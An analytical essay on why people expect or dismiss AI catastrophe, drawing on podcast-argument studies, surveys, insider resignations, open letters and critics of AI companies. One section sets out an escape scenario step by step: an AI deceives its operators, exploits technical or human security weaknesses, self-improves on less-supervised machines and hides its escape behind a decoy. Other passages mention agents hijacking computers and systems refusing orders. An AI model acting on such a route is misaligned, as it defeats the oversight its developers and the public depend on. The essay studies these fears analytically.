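Guests spent much of their time on current facts but disagreed about them relatively little. They disagreed far more about what AI will do and what will follow from it. Apart from definitions, they disagreed least about values. This pattern fits the adversarial collaboration between forecasters, where the two sides also differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

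These types do not separate beliefs about AI's capability from distrust of its developers. "AI will surpass people within ten years" and "no company will stop voluntarily" are both forecasts. "Greater intelligence makes a system harder to control" and "the pursuit of profit leads companies to neglect safety" are both causal claims. So the 40.1 percent could in principle consist entirely of arguments about machines or entirely of arguments about companies.

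Root disagreements also leave out whatever both sides accept. If optimists and pessimists agreed that AI companies were reckless, that recklessness could be essential to every pessimist's argument and still not appear among the root disagreements. One has to read pessimists' arguments to learn what they rely on.

### The pessimists' arguments

Koçak and colleagues used the same models to group chains that share a causal story, which they call a mechanism. Their appendix lists 32 pessimistic mechanisms for existential risk. The most common, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that AI becomes vastly more capable and pursues goals that conflict with human survival. The second most common, with 11 chains from 10 speakers, is that technology grows faster than human wisdom and oversight until accidents, recklessness or abuse cause a disaster.

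Koçak and colleagues arrange the mechanisms by topic. The table below sorts them differently, by what goes wrong, and this sorting is not theirs. The title of each mechanism determines its group. If the title names no failure, the first step that names one does. The groups are:

- **Control:** the AI resists, escapes or baffles the people in charge of it.
- **Pace:** technology advances faster than safety or oversight.
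- **Conduct:** people neglect safety, fail to understand the danger or abuse AI.
- **Displacement:** AI takes over people's place in the world.

| What goes wrong | Mechanisms, with the number of chains | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Misaligned superintelligence (14), self-improving AI escapes (10), intelligence gap (6), alien minds (5), hostile uprising (4), failures allow no second chance (3), networked AIs (2), self-preservation (1) | 45 | 39% |
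| Pace | Technology outpaces human control (11), AI progress outpaces safety (9) | 20 | 17% |
| Conduct: developers and researchers | Complacency and denial (6), unsafe scaling (4), premature release of open models (1), militarized robots (1) | 12 | 10% |
| Conduct: powerful organizations or states | Concentrated power leads to authoritarian control (7) | 7 | 6% |
| Conduct: malicious users | AI empowers malevolent people (3), fragile societies (1) | 4 | 3% |
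| Conduct: politicians | Leaders do not understand AI (2) | 2 | 2% |
| Displacement | Successor species (7), loss of human agency (2), machines outlast people (2), competitive selection (2), merging with machines (1), sexual technology (1), premature replacement of people (1) | 16 | 14% |
| Other, or no cause given | Loss of all consciousness (3) and six mechanisms with one chain each | 9 | 8% |

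The total is 115 chains, more than the 106 pessimistic conclusions, presumably because some conclusions have more than one chain.

The most common reason in this sorting is that AI would be hard to control. Speakers blame developers or researchers in only 12 chains, or 19 if the powerful organizations blamed in other chains are AI companies. Few of those 12 are about greed. In the six on complacency, people do not grasp the danger, and researchers and institutions deny it because it is unsettling. Only the chain about militarized robots involves companies that deny making weapons while accepting military contracts. None of the 32 mechanisms includes a commercial race between AI companies. The two chains on competitive selection, both from the same speaker, are about competition among artificial minds.

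Capability has no separate row because most of the mechanisms in every group depend on very capable AI. The guests treat capability as necessary for catastrophe but rarely as sufficient.

The 20 chains in the pace group are the hardest to interpret, because oversight can fall behind either when AI improves very fast or when companies refuse to wait. A person who blames the companies would count these chains under conduct, raising its total to 45, the same as control. The ten chains about self-improving AI are also ambiguous, since they describe systems that both escape and improve faster than people can supervise them. The models' grouping adds some uncertainty too, because DeepSeek and Claude both supported only about three-quarters of the final mechanisms.

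The catalog above may also leave out some distrust because of how the models assigned topics. They gave each conclusion one to three topics, and corporate power, arms races and market competition were all separate topics. A guest's complaint about corporate power entered the catalog only if the models also assigned it to existential risk.

| Topic | Conclusions | Share that were pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
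| Pace of AI development and deployment | 427 | 29% |
| Alignment and control | 324 | 51% |
| Existential risk | 209 | 51% |
| Corporate and state power | 138 | 73% |
| Market competition and monopoly | 37 | 38% |
| Geopolitical competition and arms races | 31 | 61% |

Guests were much more pessimistic about corporate and state power than about the pace of AI. But guests who were optimistic about pace may have either welcomed fast progress or thought slow progress was safe, and people can worry about corporate power without fearing catastrophe.

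### One argument, step by step

A single chain can depend on both capability and conduct. One chain in the appendix comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with the wrong goals could deceive its operators, escape and act without human control. The chain has seven premises, paraphrased here. The classification in the last column is again new.

| Premise | Depends on |
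|---|---|
| 1. The critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or get past security. | Capability |
| 2. Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet. | Conduct |
| 3. A system that understands its surroundings and can find security flaws will reach the internet. | Capability |
| 4. Security has human and technical weaknesses that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit. | Capability and control difficulty |
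| 5. The AI will exploit a weakness rather than ask people to copy it, because asking is slow and might alert them. | Control difficulty |
| 6. On a less closely supervised group of computers, it can improve itself until it is smart enough to kill everyone. | Capability, and the conduct of whoever runs the computers |
| 7. It will hide its escape and leave a decoy behind. | Control difficulty |

If AI never becomes capable enough to deceive people and find security flaws, the argument fails at the first step. Better conduct by developers weakens it less. A company could disconnect its training computers from the internet, which would make the second premise false and block the direct route in the third. But under the fourth premise, people are weaknesses too, so the AI might persuade an employee to connect it. Careful companies would make an escape harder and perhaps delay it, but Yudkowsky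 could still expect one.

The conclusion is also conditional, since it describes what a sufficiently intelligent AI with the wrong goals could do, not whether anyone will build one. In the formula for loss of control, the chain supports a high value for D (ordinary care is not enough) but gives no value for C (somebody builds such AI) or F (extraordinary care or stopping fails). Conduct matters most for F, so a chain that ends before F may understate how much distrust contributes to the speaker's overall fear.

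The models compared this chain with one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses such arguments as speculation. They found two root disagreements: whether the argument can be tested and whether it contradicts itself. Neither is about how AI companies behave.

### What members of the public write and say

The closest thing to a coded list of the public's reasons comes from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), based on a survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57 percent rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Those respondents then gave their main reason in their own words.

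| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share of those who did |
|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| AI makes it harder to know what is accurate or real | 18% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% |
| People will use AI for crime and other bad purposes | 11% |

Distrust of AI companies is not among these four, though concern about control can include it. A man in his sixties wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes." He cited both rapid progress and weak institutions, so coding his answer under control hides which worried him more. The question was also about high risk rather than catastrophe.

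Rethink Priorities asked a new sample about the 2023 statement on extinction and categorized the reasons given by the 31.2 percent who disagreed with it. The most common reason, at 36 percent, was that other problems deserved priority. 21.6 percent thought AI was not a threat yet, 8.8 percent thought people would keep it under control, and 5 percent thought it was incapable of causing harm. One respondent could not get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that dangerous AI was far away. Another had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and noted that this had not happened 39 years later.

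These people judged the danger by what AI could do, as capability extrapolation predicts, although they expected it to do little. They seldom mentioned trust in developers. One respondent argued that companies clearly control their AI because they can filter out illegal and sexual content. Another disagreed with the statement but complained that technology giants had avoided accountability for social media. If distrust were the main difference between people who fear AI and people who don't, more of those who don't would presumably have said they trusted the companies. Still, the reasons for rejecting a belief may differ from the reasons for holding it. Rethink Priorities did not code the comments of people who agreed, because many only repeated that AI was a risk.

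In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. They estimate that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear or similar weapons and 37 percent for pandemics. In an earlier British poll, YouGov included AI in a list of options, and about 17 percent chose it. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people find the idea plausible only once they see it listed, or leave it out because they fear looking silly. They did not ask people to explain their answers, so the survey cannot show why the 9 percent thought of AI.

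The most detailed answers come from 1,184 US adults whom YouGov interviewed using an AI in April 2026. The AI first asked each person what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then adapted its questions to their answers. YouGov sorted the conversations into 13 overlapping themes.

| Theme | Share who raised it |
|---|---|
| Everyday use | 63% |
| Corporate responsibility and trust | 32% |
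| Work and economic change | 29% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 21% |
| Long-term existential risk | 20% |
| Governance, regulation and power | 19% |

People who raised existential risk returned to it nearly six times on average, in conversations of at most 12 questions. That suggests strong concern, although the interviewer may have kept asking about it. YouGov defines the theme broadly, to include changes in power and large-scale harm as well as threats to humanity. It illustrates the theme with a quote from a man who expects AI to affect society more than the Industrial Revolution did, but such an effect need not be disastrous.

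YouGov does not report how many people raised both existential risk and corporate responsibility. If the two themes were unrelated, about 6 percent would have raised both, but the figure could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent. One woman aged 55 or older moved from AI's capabilities to its developers' conduct within a few sentences. She said that "AI is growing at a rate that it will start writing its own code," and then objected to Elon Musk and Sam Altman determining how her government acts.

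None of these surveys codes people's reasons for expecting catastrophe, but YouGov's transcripts could provide much of this information. About 237 people mentioned existential risk. Researchers could pick out those who feared a catastrophe and code whether each blamed AI's growing abilities, the difficulty of controlling it, the companies or something else.

### How far to trust a stated reason

YouGov's interviews invited people to address AI executives, which encourages them to talk about AI companies, so the 32 percent probably overstates how often distrust comes to mind unprompted. YouGov used the same opening with more than 1,200 adults in the United Kingdom, and trust, control and misuse were prominent worries there too. The consultancy Slingshot Strategies used a more neutral question for its *Focus Poll* (2026), asking 1,087 US adults to say aloud how they felt about AI. Lack of regulation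 was among the most common worries, along with job loss and misinformation, and a few people remarked that even AI's builders did not seem to be in control. So people do raise concerns about accountability when the question does not mention executives, though wanting regulation is not the same as distrusting a company.

The reasons people give depend as much on who is speaking as on the question. YouGov's interviewees chose to chat with an AI, and YouGov does not claim that they represent the country. Fridman's guests are even less typical. Many are prominent in technology, and some run AI companies or may want to work with them, which could make them reluctant to accuse developers. Across all AI topics, technical staff from industry were less likely than academics to draw pessimistic conclusions, while guests from the arts and media were more likely. The odds that a conclusion was pessimistic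 were also about 47 percent higher after ChatGPT's release. Growing AI capability might explain that increase, but so might changes in Fridman's guests or questions.

Two doctoral students checked the chains that the models extracted from 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They did not check the root disagreements or the catalog of mechanisms. Two of the three models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the study relied partly on AI companies' own products to measure how often guests blamed AI companies. Nothing suggests that this biased the results, but a second analysis with human coders would be reassuring.

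Even a perfect record of what people say would not reveal what caused their beliefs. Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasoning people express may not match the private reasoning behind their opinions. They found that pessimistic conclusions came with slightly more premises than optimistic ones (an average of 5.85 versus 5.47), and suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue harder. If so, the audience influenced the arguments. Someone who first became afraid because she distrusted an executive might present a technical case because it sounds more serious, while someone first alarmed by a chart might talk about greedy companies because listeners understand greed more easily.

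People are especially unlikely to name a cause of their belief if admitting to it would make the belief look foolish. In two chains, optimistic guests attributed the fear of AI to a century of stories about robots taking over. In another, an optimist attributed it to the status anxiety of men who are used to being the smartest in the room. Neither explanation appears in any pessimistic mechanism. Yet in four pessimistic chains, guests describe machines rising up against their makers, as in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. They may have reached that scenario by reasoning and then used a familiar name for it, or the stories may have given them the idea.

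## Insiders who expect catastrophe and critics who do not

Writers argued that AI could destroy humanity before any of the companies that people now distrust existed. Their early arguments show how much of the case does not depend on blaming an AI company.

### The argument before the companies

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine far more intelligent than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That condition concerns the machine rather than its makers. Good was hopeful about such a machine and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one soon.

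Good later changed his mind. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), in 1998, 17 years before OpenAI existed, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that well-intentioned builders might choose the wrong goal, or choose the right one and build an AI that does something else. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains no exception for honest and careful developers.

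The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, he and others reason that the King Midas problem, self-preservation and rapid self-improvement combine to produce an AI that can anticipate any attempt to correct it. This reasoning does not depend on the builder's character. In the formula for loss of control, it supports a high value for D (ordinary care is not enough) but provides little evidence about F (extraordinary care or stopping fails).

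Bostrom did discuss developers' conduct elsewhere in the book. With Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, he had developed a mathematical model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in which no team wants a disaster but each can gain speed by skimping on safety. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can letting them know more about one another's progress.

### How competition and company conduct entered

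In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication about the AI industry. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The email later became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its founding in December, it said the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

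The founders feared the technology and distrusted Google, but they trusted themselves. They may have distrusted Google because its co-founder Larry Page, according to the newsletter's sources, dismissed efforts to prevent extinction from AI as "speciesist."

Six years later, a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic and promised to emphasize safety more. Dario Amodei explains his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He had concluded that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it," so a careful company could reduce the danger from its own models and set an example for others. He calls this a "race to the top." His plan makes sense only if other developers would be less careful without Anthropic's example, though he does not accuse OpenAI of anything in this account.

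By 2024, employees were making similar complaints about their own employers. Jan Leike left OpenAI and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers from greater inequality to human extinction, and argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

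The signers wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail. These demands are all about accountability, and none would directly make a superintelligence easier to control. But the signers also named loss of control as a danger, so they were adding distrust of the companies to the older argument rather than replacing it.

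### Four combinations of trust and expectation

The table gives examples of people who trust or distrust AI developers and who do or do not expect catastrophe.

| | Low expectation of catastrophe | High expectation of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust in developers** | Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, who dismiss the fear and invest heavily in AI | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts extinction within a decade above 10 percent and says his employer is trying its best |
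| **Low trust in developers** | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who see talk of extinction as useful to the industry | Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and says neither it nor OpenAI acts responsibly |

Huang's and Bezos's remarks come from a collection in The Obsolete Newsletter. Huang, whose company makes most of the chips for training large AI models, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology because "all it's doing is processing data." In 2018, Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. When they trust developers, both men are partly trusting their own companies, and they spoke years before the hacking incidents of 2026. Huang also said that no AI should be able to learn without a human involved, so even he thinks developers need limits.

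A person's place in the table can depend on which developer one asks about. Hubinger vouches for Anthropic, but not for its competitors. His colleague Samuel Marks says companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" rivals, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon found Anthropic's safety work sincere, but no longer believes any company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* on the Greek site Reporter.gr.

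Hubinger's example shows that people can expect catastrophe without distrusting their own company. A stronger example would be someone who trusts every developer and still expects catastrophe. Yudkowsky's argument allows for such a person, but he criticizes the companies himself. Gebru and Bender show that people can distrust developers without expecting catastrophe.

Distrust could still be the main cause of most people's fear, just as smoking causes most lung cancer even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. The table can't show how common each combination is, because everybody in it chose to speak publicly. An engineer who trusts her employer and expects no disaster has little reason to resign or write an essay.

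### Critics who distrust the companies

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Bender, Gebru and others, describes language models as stitching together words according to probability, without reference to meaning. Bender and Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise salvation through AI and people who warn of doom both exaggerate what it can do. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then switch to warning about it.

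These critics think that AI is much weaker than its makers claim and that talk of extinction helps the makers, though someone could easily hold either belief without the other. Swoboda and colleagues call a common version of the second belief the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to shift attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI instead of today's.

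Even if all of this were true, AI could still be dangerous, because a real danger can also distract people from other harms. The argument can lower someone's expectation of catastrophe only by giving them a reason to discount warnings from the industry.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI poses a grave danger. She thinks an executive would be 80 percent likely to warn the public if the danger were real and 10 percent likely if it were not. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise her estimate to about 30 percent. A more cynical listener also starts at 5 percent but thinks the executive is 80 percent likely to give the warning either way, because it attracts investors. Her estimate should stay at 5 percent.

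The cynical listener should lower her estimate only if she thinks warnings are more likely when there is no danger, perhaps because companies use them to make disappointing products seem powerful. If she put the chance of a warning at 90 percent without danger and 80 percent with it, her estimate would fall from about 5 percent to about 4.5 percent. So distrust can stop a warning from frightening people, but in this example it only slightly reduces the fear they already had. The low starting estimate must come from something else, which for Bender and Gebru is probably their view of language models.

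Other critics give reasons that don't depend on their opinion of AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called it very unlikely that AI would escape control and destroy humanity. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

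Critics also suspect that companies warn of extinction to advertise their products. This suspicion grew in 2026 because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Quartz interpreted Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement." Some people also dismissed his September call for slower progress as a marketing ploy, the blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic was then reportedly aiming for a valuation of almost $2 trillion, Nolan notes.

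The simplest reply is that the warnings came before the companies. Good published his half a century before OpenAI existed, and Altman called AI a threat to humanity before he had an AI company to promote. AI companies therefore did not invent the fear, though they may later have found it useful.

A better reply is that many people who gain nothing from the companies give the same warning. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction alongside executives. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly, so he was not warning out of distrust of his former employer. The cynical listener in the example above has no reason to treat his warning like an executive's, though she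 can still think he is honest but mistaken.

The Obsolete Newsletter also argues that if fear of extinction were good for business, one would expect more technology executives to spread it. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Musk was the only serving head of a large technology company who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. But these companies already had profitable products, and a young laboratory with little to sell may gain more from claiming that its future models could end the world.

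Altman's change in tone fits more than one explanation. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay on the future of AI, the only downside he specified was change in labor markets. The newsletter suggests that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators made founders sound more cheerful as their companies grew. If the warnings were marketing, one might instead expect them to grow louder as there was more to sell. But a reader replied that Altman could have used fear to attract funding for OpenAI and dropped it once safety became an obstacle to profit. The newsletter's author agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

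Coxon denied that the fear was marketing. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and voice their fears in private, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. A marketing campaign would require them to voice those fears in public. He was also leaving the industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so he had less to gain from promoting it.

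Anthropic's prospectus for investors is weaker evidence of Amodei's beliefs than it may seem. According to NDTV, 94 of its 335 pages are warnings, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and can be sued for leaving one out, so lawyers would probably have included the warning whether or not Amodei believed it.

People who share an AI developer's fears can still distrust the developer. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, takes the danger from AI seriously, but in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* he criticizes a draft federal law that he says Anthropic quietly circulated. He says the government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk to a single federal court, and the order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also take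 away the states' power to halt a dangerous model. If his description is right, Anthropic's position on accountability was weaker than its public warnings suggested. That is not evidence that the warnings were insincere, since Anthropic's leaders could fear AI and also dislike giving officials the power to stop them.

### Insiders who warn while they build

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed the statement.

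The open letter by frontier lab employees did not mention extinction or call for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi argues that this vagueness was deliberate and let people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people had to coordinate "to survive." Both signed, so the number of signatures does not show how many employees expect catastrophe.

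Soares criticized the same vagueness. He found it strange to call a good outcome "not guaranteed" when experts disagree over whether the technology's chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. He said officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed similarly about it.

The next table sorts the reasons insiders gave in 2026. It groups competitive pressure with distrust of rivals because the two often occur together, although a company can feel pressure from a competitor it trusts. A dash means the cited statements do not give that reason, though the person may still accept it.

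| Person or text | Capability | Control difficulty | Rivals and competition | Own employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | AI may soon automate AI research | People may be unable to understand or control the results | Nobody wants to slow down alone | – |
| Amodei, September essay | AI is speeding up its own development | More capable agents with the same faults could do great damage | Commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom | Admits less severe incidents at Anthropic |
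| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | – | Existing methods only "nudge" AI toward better behavior | Companies fear less responsible competitors | Commercial pressure affects all developers |
| Xerxes, Google DeepMind | – | Tests cannot show whether AI will keep behaving well when it matters | – | – |
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | AI may start an intelligence explosion | – | Nobody will stop alone | – |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | AI will soon be able to hack anything | Self-improving systems may refuse orders | Competition makes compromises on safety inevitable | Neither of his employers acted responsibly |
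| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | – | Agents are breaking into real businesses | OpenAI has been bad for the world | Google's Pentagon deal lacked binding limits |

Most of these insiders think AI is hard to control, and most worry about competition. Only the two who left directly accuse their own employer. People who distrust their employer may be more likely to leave, but staying can also make people more careful about what they say. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" had another reason to avoid accusations, since they wanted the companies' support.

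Amodei gives two reasons for his change of position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a group of agents could behave. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though this would not kill very many people or permanently end human control. He expects the possible damage to increase if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

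He also explains why he did not support a pause in 2023. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very well, so studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. More capable AI, he says, increased the danger but also made it possible to learn how to reduce it. His view is more complicated than simple capability extrapolation, in which progress only adds to the fear.

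Altman says the attack affected him too. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei's proposals also reflect some distrust of AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company and check whether it "is actually following" the practices it claims to follow. Such evaluators would be unnecessary if people could trust the companies' claims. Amodei committed Anthropic to the same inspections, though he presumably expected it to do well.

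In his November essay, Amodei says that the right choices could make AI's risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He therefore gives conduct an unusually large role. In the formula, he thinks P can be very small if F is, because enough care would work. Zvi doubts this, and objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts rather than argues that competent work and moderate caution would be enough. Amodei's critics can therefore expect catastrophe even if they believe what he says about his intentions.

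### Why people resign

Shaya Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in the summer of 2026, believes that the company selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that this belief makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay ahead, because if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then helping it stay ahead seems altruistic.

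Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any capabilities research, later decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. This account suggests that trusting one's own company can add to the danger when combined with distrust of the others. OpenAI's founders had reasoned similarly about Google. Amodei acknowledges part of the problem. He writes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

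According to Reporter.gr, Coxon thought things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. But he was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. MPR News reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Many of them probably knew little about Anthropic beforehand and had to decide whether to trust a stranger's account of it.

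David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The comparison suggests he thinks strict procedures could make AI development much safer. Someone who believed no amount of care would be enough would more likely call for development to stop.

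Many resignations have little to do with extinction. Turner left Google DeepMind after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026, warning that the world was "in peril," but he blamed several connected crises, not just AI. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans to put ads in ChatGPT, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*.

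Petitions can be just as easy to misread. TechRadar reports in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter against loosening restrictions on military AI. They were objecting to how people might use AI under a government contract. Counting every resignation and petition as a warning of extinction would greatly exaggerate how many insiders expect it.

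### Recruitment and shared beliefs

People in AI safety may also fear catastrophe because of whom they know and how they entered the field. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that how the community recruits people and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read about extinction on a forum, get career advice from an organization that shares the concern, and then publish research that brings in other students.

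Such a process could spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Medical schools also recruit people who think disease is important and then teach them more about it. But the process makes agreement within the community weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same conclusion separately.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a more hostile account in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority), and connect those ideologies to eugenics. The paper is a history and critique of ideas, so it cannot show how many laboratory employees hold these views or whether those who do would worry less without them.

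"Pacing the Frontier" gives rough numbers on differences between companies. Andrew Trask, whom Zvi quotes, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. Recruitment could explain much of this difference, since Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. But employees may also have become more worried after joining, or signed because their chief executive had. Not signing is even harder to interpret, because some employees may never have seen the letter.

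The number of signers also exaggerates how much independent judgment the letter represents. If n people make equally uncertain estimates with an average pairwise correlation of r, their average is as informative as that of n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent people. With 1,224 people and a hypothetical correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. Even modest influence among colleagues therefore greatly reduces the weight of a long list of names.

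Marks says that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," which could mean that people become more afraid as they learn more. Senior staff see more of the unreleased models and more of the companies' decisions, but many of them joined when AI safety was a smaller field that attracted mainly people who were already worried. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by interviewing new employees when they arrive and again several years later, even if they have left.

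The critics also form a close community. Hanna is research director of an institute that Gebru founded, and she and Bender host a podcast together. Their agreement that the danger is exaggerated is no more independent than the agreement among Anthropic's safety researchers that it is real.
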